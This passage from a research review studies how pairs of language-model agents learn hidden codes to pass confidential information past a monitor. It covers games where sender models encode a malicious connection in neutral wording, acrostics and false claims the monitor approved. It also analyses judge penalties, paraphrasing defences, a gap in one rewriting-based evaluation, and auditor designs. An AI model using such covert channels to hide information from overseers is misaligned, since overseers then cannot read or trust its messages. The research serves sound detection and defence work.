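|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% | 47 points |
| Stages of the day | 82% | 97% | 0% | 51 points |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% | 9 points (−1 to 21) |
| Inspection summaries | 65% | 25% | 31% | 0 points (−9 to 9) |

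With weather, the receiver could read the favoured mapping before it had learned anything. It misread the conflicting mapping at first, but feedback had corrected this by round eight. Shared expectations gave no clear advantage over the stronger reference strategy with compass directions or inspection summaries.

The compass result is puzzling because senders and receivers had agreed perfectly when asked separately. The separate question asked each agent for the answer most likely to match the other's, while in the game the receiver had to infer a mapping that the sender had already fixed. The receiver may then have relied less on the familiar order north, east, south, west than on the order from calm to storm. Whatever the reason, agreement on separate questions can overstate how much of a code two agents share in the game.

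The weather result supports the prediction that agents first learn codes based on meanings they already share. But the hidden values were numbers, which are easy to match to a scale of severity because both have an order. The same sentences would not give agents this starting point if the values were, for example, four names with no order.

Agents can match messages to values by order alone, even when the messages have no meaning. Dineen and colleagues gave pairs of Sol agents 64 strings of random letters as messages for 64 numbered values, so each message could carry up to six bits. The pairs were right about 91% of the time before their first round, against 1.6% by chance, and 97% after 24 rounds. Both agents saw all the strings, each in its own shuffled order, so they had probably sorted them alphabetically. Pairs given 64 sentences that combined weather with time of day and altitude started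 at about 88%.

Random letter strings are not coarse semantic cues, but the code worked with them from the start. Like the weather sentences, they are messages that the two copies of the model can both put in the same order. The test is artificial in an important way, since the agents were allowed to signal and could both see the full set of messages, while agents that write free text have no such list to sort.

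Scores from a couple of dozen rounds can teach a receiver an unhelpful mapping if the list of sentences is short, but not if it is long. When the sender shifted the 64-sentence weather mapping by half its length, the receiver's accuracy was 0% before play and 3% after 24 rounds. The sender used only 24 of the sentences during play, and in the final tests the receiver misread every unused sentence that the researchers tried, apparently because the receiver still followed the natural order. With 16 sentences and the same shift by half, accuracy rose from 3% to 69%.

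### Codes chosen without feedback

Some experiments give models no feedback and record the codes they invent when asked. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, a sender and a receiver received the same ten images, and each invented its own vocabulary for them. The receiver then tried to identify an image from the sender's description without seeing the sender's vocabulary. Two copies of GPT-4o succeeded in up to 71% of rounds with flags and 60% with photographs, compared with 10% by chance. Their success rate was on average about 30 percentage points higher than that of the best pairs of different models. Showing the receiver the sender's vocabulary helped mixed pairs more than matched pairs, which suggests that the copies had already guessed part of it.

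The same experiment had a condition in which senders described an image in ordinary language. When limited to a single word, GPT-4o often invented one without being asked to. Some of its words for photographs, such as "Surfdog", clearly combine the names of things in the picture. For arrangements of geometric shapes it produced "Varok" and "Zylo", which mean nothing to anyone else. The model seems to have built on familiar words when the image had an obvious name and used arbitrary ones when it didn't. Because this difference is between kinds of image, it doesn't show which kind of word the model learns to use first.

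Dineen and colleagues report that Zolkowski and others (2026) found language models can hide information in ordinary text on request without being given an encoding scheme, and that Rippin and others (2026) found separately prompted models choose similar schemes. Similar choices would give a pair of agents the tendency towards a common code that the starting problem in Section 2 requires. But a model asked to hide information draws on whatever it has read about steganography, so its schemes may differ from those that agents would find by chance while trying to raise a score.

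Agents' preferences also affect which code they settle on once feedback begins. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues found that populations that could choose any letter of the alphabet settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly chose it in their first round. When A was missing, some models showed no measurable preference at first, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. This bias appeared only after agents had both succeeded and failed, because they then treated the letters differently when choosing their next move. Testing preferences before feedback therefore cannot fully predict which code agents will reach.

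In another experiment by Dineen and colleagues, agents were more accurate with feedback but may not have learned from it. Sol pairs wrote their own weather descriptions for 16 values. Average accuracy before play was 59% whether or not the game would include feedback. After 24 rounds, it was 100% with feedback and 38% without. However, all four pairs with feedback made no errors from the first round onward, so they were already accurate before any score could have helped them. They knew from the prompt that scores would follow, which may have changed how they approached the task, or four games per condition may have been too few for a reliable comparison.

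### Updates in the sender's own words

The hardest test removed both the list and the permission. A security company's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had orders to keep this confidential from a customer's agent. Each round, it wrote a one-sentence update of 12 to 20 words based on the same public report. A monitor compared each update with the report and could block the update. The customer's agent then chose a connection to block, and the team scored if it chose the malicious one.

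Unlike in the sentence-selection games, the sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked, so it got more than one bit of feedback and didn't have to guess how the receiver had read its words. This made failures far more useful, because if the receiver read an update as "birch", the sender could save that wording for rounds in which birch was the malicious connection.

Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds, always with Sol as receiver and monitor.

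| Sender | Final accuracy | Standard deviation between games | Updates delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 2.6 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 6.7 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 38.2 points | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 8.5 points | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 9.9 points | 10% |

The three low scores have different causes. Nearly all of Sonnet's final updates failed the checks, and each failure counted as a wrong answer, so its score fell below the 25% expected by chance. In the sentence-selection games, where nobody could reject a summary, Sol had learned to interpret Sonnet's summaries with accuracy well above chance. Luna's updates passed the checks, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Opus established a channel in three games out of ten, so few of its games scored near its average.

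Dineen and colleagues suggest that Sol and Terra have crossed a capability threshold. The models may instead differ in how strictly they follow the order to keep the finding confidential. Luna may have been unable to use a code consistently or may not have attempted to. Repeating Luna's games with permission to signal would separate the two explanations.

Small changes in the set-up also seem to matter for Sol, and its pairs do not achieve the near-perfect result of the security task under all conditions. All seven Sol pairs established a channel through free text in an earlier version that permitted signalling, but only two of 20 did in an earlier version with a confidentiality rule. Those versions also differed in the report, the monitor and the sender's feedback, so the rule alone may not account for the drop.

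Where a channel did form, it was a private code that the receiver needed its history to read. When the researchers removed that history and showed Sol the same final updates, accuracy fell to about 26% for its own messages and 27% for Terra's. Assuming 25% accuracy without any message, Sol's updates added 73.8 points for the receiver with a history and 1.2 for the one without, a normalised steganographic gap of about 0.98. Both receivers were the same model, so a difference in skill can't explain the gap.

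The receiver still read about 96% of Sol's final updates correctly when its history contained only the latest eight rounds, in which each connection comes up twice on average. When the researchers replaced an update with one that Sol had written for another connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests.

### What the wording shows about order

The final updates differ only slightly. In the first Sol game, the updates for one connection contained the phrase "the investigation team remains assigned", and those for another contained "the assigned team continues investigating". Both are equally neutral, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to think of a particular connection.

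Some signals were coarser and lay in the choice of content. Sol included a false or doubtful detail in 42 of its 160 final updates, writing that somebody was already reviewing or investigating the logs, although the report stated only that the logs were available. Four updates from Sol and Terra instead opened with words whose initials spelled the name of the connection, and one successful Opus game relied on the initials of adjectives. Such initials are a public code, and the receiver could read 13 of 16 updates from that Opus game without any history.

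Dineen and colleagues set aside the acrostics and every update that added a claim. For the remaining 228 updates, the receiver was right in 220 cases with its history and in 63 without it. The absence of an added claim could still be a clue in some of these. But if only one connection's updates contained such a claim, ruling out that connection would leave three to choose from, and a guess among them would be right about a third of the time. Most of the receiver's accuracy must have come from fine differences in wording.

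This result counts against a simple rule that agents must master coarse cues before they can use fine ones. The pairs started at chance, so they had no cue that an inexperienced receiver could already read, and they ended with a private code based largely on wording. The payload was also neutral, much as in the fairer test that Section 3 proposed for the loan task. A warm tone has no natural connection to "cedar" or "dune", so the agents found another way to signal them.

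But the design limited the use of coarse cues such as tone. The sender had one short sentence about an unchanging report, the monitor could block unsupported content, and two distinguishable tones could not have separated four connections. The agents used fine wording when little else was available, so the experiment doesn't show that they would prefer it to tone if they could freely choose either.

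The order in which the cues appeared is also unknown. The appendices classify only the final updates, and in the main games the researchers tested accuracy with frozen records only before the first round and after the last. A pair could have started with an added claim or a readable set of initials, used it to earn its first successes, and then moved to subtler wording. It could just as well have found a phrase that happened to work in round 3 and kept it. To distinguish these histories, one could take the updates from each stage of a game in the saved transcripts, give them to a receiver without a history, and note which features of the wording already tracked the malicious connection. If that receiver did better on messages from round 10 than on those from round 60, the pair would have moved from a public code to a private one, as the loan model may have done. Rewording the messages can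 disrupt such a code once it exists, so when an overseer steps in also matters.

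## How the overseer's checks change which channel is learned

An overseer influences learning whenever its checks change the reward for using a channel. It can penalise messages that look suspicious, or rewrite messages so that part of the hidden information never arrives. Under either check, agents should tend towards the easiest channel whose reward the check does not greatly reduce. The channel has to appear often enough in the model's outputs for training to reinforce it, and keep enough of its reward to be worth using.

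### Accuracy multiplied by a discount

The reward in the reinforcement-learning runs of Schulz and colleagues shows how a penalty works. A judge model reads each answer and gives it a suspicion rating *s* from 1 to 10. The rating sets a discount,

*d* = 1 − (1 − *c*) × (*s* − 1)/9,

which equals 1 at the lowest rating and falls in a straight line to a floor *c* at the highest. The floor was 0.1 in the algebra runs and 0.5 in the packing runs. The reward is then

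*R* = *a* × *d* + 0.1 × *f*,

where *a* is the share of hidden values that the decoder recovers, and *f* is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if not. The format term doesn't depend on the channel, so the examples below leave it out.

If the hidden values are yes or no, the decoder guesses about half of them correctly, so an innocent-looking answer with no code still earns about 0.5. With a floor of 0.1, a perfect code earns less than 0.5 once its suspicion rating passes 6. With a floor of 0.5, a perfect code never earns less than using no code, however suspicious it looks.

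A hypothetical example with two channels shows how the preferred one can switch. Before training, the "easy" channel appears in 10% of a model's answers, conveys 95% of the values and gets a rating of 5. The "quiet" channel appears in 1% of answers, conveys 70% of the values and gets a rating of 1. The other 89% contain no code and get a reward of 0.5. Under the update rule in Section 1, the initial push on a channel is roughly its share of answers times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

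| Check | Reward, easy channel | Reward, quiet channel | Initial push, easy channel | Initial push, quiet channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.0015 |
| Judge, floor 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Judge, floor 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.0019 |
| Judge, floor 0.1, and a rating of 7 for the easy channel | 0.38 | 0.70 | −0.011 | 0.0021 |

A penalty can change which channel is best without changing which one the model learns first. When the floor drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the quiet channel becomes the better one, but the easy channel still gets about three times as much reinforcement because it appears ten times as often. The model would probably learn the easy channel first and might move to the quiet one later, if it still produced any examples of the quiet one. Training discourages the easy channel from the start only when that channel's reward falls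 below the average, as in the last row.

This switch is predicted from the formula and has not been observed. In most of these runs Schulz and colleagues supplied the code, so the penalty could change how neatly the model used it but not which code it used. The model did use the code more neatly, and its average rating fell from 2.6 to 1.1 when it had to pass on given values in algebra answers, and from 3.3 to 1.2 in the packing run that rewarded every value.

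The larger model that learned the packing task from its outcome alone was more conspicuous, with an average rating of 5.2 over the run and about 4 near the end. With a floor of 0.5, a rating of 5.2 reduces the reward by only 23%. The model reached full accuracy at step 30, and the rating was still falling when training stopped at step 40, so the model may have learned to use the code before learning to make it inconspicuous.

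### What the judge notices

Schulz and colleagues checked their judge's ratings on hundreds of answers with and without codes. Ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, while answers that began with stray digits or unrelated words averaged between 8.7 and 9.9. Most codes that changed only the layout scored close to ordinary answers. The judge therefore detected inserted words far more than layout changes, so a reward based on its ratings should steer a model away from inserting words.

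The test required codes that a program could add to an existing text, which ruled out codes in the answer's own wording or tone. It therefore doesn't show whether this judge would rate a warm or cold summary as suspicious.

The judge's instructions also matter. For one formatting code, 91% of answers passed as innocent when the judge was told to look for anything that didn't serve the task, but only 64% passed when its instructions mentioned hidden information. The two tests also used different answers and numbers of symbols, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Schulz and colleagues add that a judge given a description of a layout code could decode it.

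A public code can survive a check even when the judge has been told to look for codes, because the judge may not apply its instructions well. The monitor in the security task of Dineen and colleagues had instructions to block coded messages and any claim that the public report did not support. It still approved every final update from GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including the four acrostics and the 42 updates in which Sol claimed that somebody was already reviewing or investigating the logs.

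When a model learns a channel that loses it little reward, the overseer's check is not always the reason. In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, using tone lost the model almost no reward, but the run with the reversed penalty suggests that the model's own habits mattered more than the check.

### Rewriting as a test of where information lies

An overseer can also have another model paraphrase each message. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes everything else, it should remove a code in the wording but leave one in the meaning, so whether the code survives indicates where the information is hidden.

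Anwar and colleagues tested this on six codes whose location they knew. They call a code structural if it lies in the layout, syntactic if it lies in the choice of words or the form of sentences, and semantic if it lies in what the text asserts. These labels don't indicate how coarse or fine a code is. They built two codes of each kind for the loan task, including the semantic codes described in Section 1. Each code carries one bit, the applicant's nationality, and most repeat it throughout the summary.

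The researchers supplied all six codes. For each code, they prompted a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write about 2,500 summaries that followed its rule, and a program and a judge removed those that broke the rule or openly hinted at nationality. They then removed the rule from the prompt and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the remaining summaries. The copy learned to write such summaries from applications and, as a separate task, to decide "accept" or "reject" from a summary. No model discovered any of these codes through reinforcement learning, so the results are not evidence of which kind a model would find first.

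The table shows how often the trained model made the correct decision from 1,000 new summaries per code. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and decisions based only on the applicant's finances would be right about 70% of the time. The light rewriter was instructed to keep every detail and the structure of the text, while the heavy rewriter was instructed to replace every surface feature that might hide a code.

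| Where the code lay | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Codes in the meaning survived both rewriters, even though at least two thirds of the adjacent word pairs in the heavily rewritten summaries were new. The light rewriter also barely changed the layout, even though layout doesn't affect meaning, presumably because its instructions were to keep the structure. Survival alone therefore doesn't prove that a code lies in the meaning, since the rewriter may just have left it alone.

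Accuracy with one wording code fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing, probably because a rewriter told to choose different words often swaps two synonyms and so reverses the code. The channel still carries some information, since a receiver that learned to reverse its reading would be right 62% of the time. The trained model also fell well below the 70% accuracy possible from the applicant's income and expenses, so it had apparently come to rely on the code and neglect those figures.

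Heavy rewriting also lost or changed relevant content in 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for light rewriting, according to a model that compared the originals with the rewrites. One rewrite changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same figure. On summaries without any code, heavy rewriting lowered a reader's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applicants it should reject fell from 67% to 59%. Lost or changed facts therefore explain little of the large drops for wording codes, though they would matter to a bank that used the rewrites.

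These results expose a weakness in a test that Anthropic used to evaluate its model Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators rewrite a trained model's successful reasoning, then train one copy of the earlier base model on the originals and another on the rewrites. If both copies perform equally well, evaluators take this as evidence that the trained model's success did not depend on a hidden code. But a code carried by the text's meaning survives rewriting, so both copies can learn it and the test misses it. Anwar and colleagues tried only the rewriting step, and they note that codes arising from reinforcement learning may be less tidy than theirs and easier to disrupt.

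### Rewriting before and after a code exists

Dineen and colleagues used rewriting on a code that the agents had developed themselves. A separate Sol agent rewrote the final updates from the ten security games between Sol agents. The rewriter saw only the message and the public report, and the receiver kept its record of the original wording. Accuracy fell from 158 of 160 decisions (98.8%) to 72 (45%), with a significant drop in nine of the ten games.

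Some rewrites changed the facts as well as the wording. In 45 of the 160, the original said that logs were available or awaiting review, and the rewrite said they were under active review. The researchers identified 28 cases in which the original kept to the report and the rewrite stated the same facts. The receiver was right on all 28 originals but on only 12 (43%) of the rewrites. The drop is about as large when the facts stay the same, which supports the view that much of this code lay in wording.

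Three more pairs of Sol agents had their messages rewritten from the first exchange. Each sender's history contained its original wording, while the receiver's contained only the rewrites. These pairs learned more slowly than three matched pairs without rewriting. All three were behind at round 20, and by round 60 they had reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while each matched pair had reached 100%.

The measures *J* and *V* from Section 2 help to reconcile the two results. Let *P*(*m*′ | *m*) be the probability that the rewriter turns message *m* into *m*′. An ideal receiver that knows the habits of both the sender and the rewriter would reach

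*V*′ = (1/*K*) × Σₘ′ maxₛ Σₘ *P*(*m*′ | *m*) × *q*ˢ(*m* | *s*).

The maximum of a sum is never larger than the sum of the separate maxima, so *V*′ cannot exceed *V*. A rewriter without access to the payload cannot add information about it, but may preserve much of that information, for example by turning four distinct updates into four other distinct updates. In that case *V*′ equals *V*, but the accuracy of a receiver trained on the old wording can still fall sharply.

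The fall to 45% therefore shows only that the receivers could not read the new wording; the payload may have survived. In the games with rewriting from the start, the receivers learned from the rewrites, so those rewrites must have carried enough information to support at least 75% accuracy. To measure how much information survives in an established channel, one could freeze the sender, keep rewriting its messages and let the receiver learn from feedback for another 60 rounds. If accuracy returned to nearly 100%, the rewriter would have changed only how the information was encoded.

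Three games are so few that even with three successes, the true success rate could be as low as 29% at the 95% confidence level. The altered facts are also harder to discount here, because the rewriter added claims of active review 74 times in these games. If it did so more often for one connection than for another, its errors could have become part of the code. In only ten of the 48 final tests did the original and the rewrite both keep to the report and agree on the facts. The receiver was right in nine of these ten, compared with two when it had no history, but it was also right in six when it saw a standard reply that carried no information. Ten cases are too few to show whether the agents moved their code into the meaning of the text.

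When the overseer rewrites messages, selection would favour a move from codes in the wording to codes in the meaning, because the reward depends on accuracy after rewriting and a code in the meaning keeps more of its value. Rewriting from the start may therefore encourage coarse semantic cues, whereas a judge that penalises anything odd mainly discourages inserted words. Nobody has tested this by letting agents choose freely among channels under each check.

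### What a reader without the code can recover

Rewriting the summaries failed to detect the two codes carried by their meaning, but comparing two readers' decisions detected both. Anwar and colleagues trained a comparison reader on 1,500 ordinary loan summaries, and it learned to make decisions with 68.2% accuracy. They then gave it the coded summaries. The intended receiver decided correctly every time, and it beat the comparison reader by 27 to 52 percentage points across the six codes.

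The expected advantage is about 30 points, since finances allow 70% accuracy and the code allows 100%. Four of the codes came close to this, at 27 to 34 points. The other two, one in the layout and one in the meaning, had advantages of 52 and 48 points because the comparison reader did little better than chance.

For the layout code, much of the receiver's advantage over the comparison reader came from writing style rather than hidden information. The coded summaries happened to be long and cautious, while the comparison reader had learned from short lists, and it responded to the unfamiliar style by accepting nearly everyone. When the researchers had it restate each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. It improved because it could now read the financial information already in the text, not because it had learned the code. The receiver's advantage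 shrank from about 52 points to 35.

Restating did not help with the code in the meaning, which used summaries that criticized missing credit history and collateral. Anwar and colleagues suggest that these criticisms misled the comparison reader, while the receiver could interpret them correctly. But the criticisms appeared only for applicants whom the bank would reject, so taking them at face value should have led to the right answer. Whatever the cause, a particular model may miss a cue that looks obvious to a person, so an auditor should compare several readers before calling a code private.

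Rewriting can also translate a code for the outsider. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite coin-task reasoning that contained the four substitute words. The reward was higher when the rewritten text helped the outsider as much as the receiver, and lower when the receiver's accuracy fell. The trained rewriter nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning clearer to the outsider, while the receiver's gain stayed about the same. A rewriter trained only to preserve the receiver's answers did not eliminate the gap in this way. The method needs access to the suspected receiver and a task with known answers, so it suits targeted investigations better than routine screening.

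### Ease of learning and privacy

The two-message illustration from Section 2 makes the trade-off between ease and privacy exact. Suppose the auditor is a copy of the receiver from before it learned anything, with the same initial lean *b*₀ towards the right reading. The receiver's accuracy is 1/2 + 2*ab*, and the auditor's is 1/2 + 2*ab*₀. Both would guess without the message, so the steganographic gap is

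2*a*(*b* − *b*₀).

At the start, *b* equals *b*₀ and the gap is zero. The sender's initial incentive to use the code has a slope of 2*b*₀, and the auditor's accuracy rises at the same rate as the sender adopts the code. A larger initial lean *b*₀ therefore makes a code easier to start and easier for the auditor to read.

| Lean before learning | Trials per message for the difference to equal one standard error | Auditor's accuracy once the pair uses the code perfectly |
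|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 3 | 70% |
| 0.01 | about 1,250 | 51% |
| 0.001 | about 125,000 | 50.1% |

The argument requires an auditor that shares the receiver's expectations. Two copies of one model may agree on an odd association that a different model would never guess, which makes a hidden channel easier for them to start and harder for other models to read. Anwar and colleagues have evidence of this from a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained to write its reasoning in a cipher. Other versions of GPT-4.1 recovered more from the text than versions of the newer GPT-5 did. The researchers suggest this is because related models share useful habits or because the newer ones have stricter guardrails. An auditor built from the same model as the agents therefore seems a sensible first choice.

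Another way to read a code that depends on shared history is to log that history. In the security games, the receiver needed only its record of the latest eight rounds, which contained only the delivered messages, its own choices and the results. An overseer could log all of these, and an auditor with that log should be able to read the code about as well as the receiver does.

Public cues need a different measurement, because the gap is zero when everyone reads the message equally well. The auditor can instead measure how much the message improves decisions and check whether legitimate information explains the improvement. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the loan task, the untrained reader was 88% accurate, 18 points above the highest accuracy possible from finances alone. An auditor who knew that limit would be alerted by the extra points, even without knowing that tone carried the message.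 When nobody knows the limit, the swap test from Section 3 gives the same warning.

These checks work only if the overseer can replay a message safely and the hidden information affects decisions during the test. They also depend on which question the auditor asks. In the same loan task, asking readers for the decision revealed the effect of tone, but asking them to name the nationality revealed nothing.

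Using such a measurement as a training penalty could undo its advantage. The penalty would most reduce the reward for the cues that an auditor reads most easily, which are also the easiest for agents to start using, and so it would make private codes relatively more rewarding. Keeping the measurement out of the reward avoids adding that pressure, but a private code could still develop later, since the loan model's summaries seem to have become less public while its penalty was close to zero.
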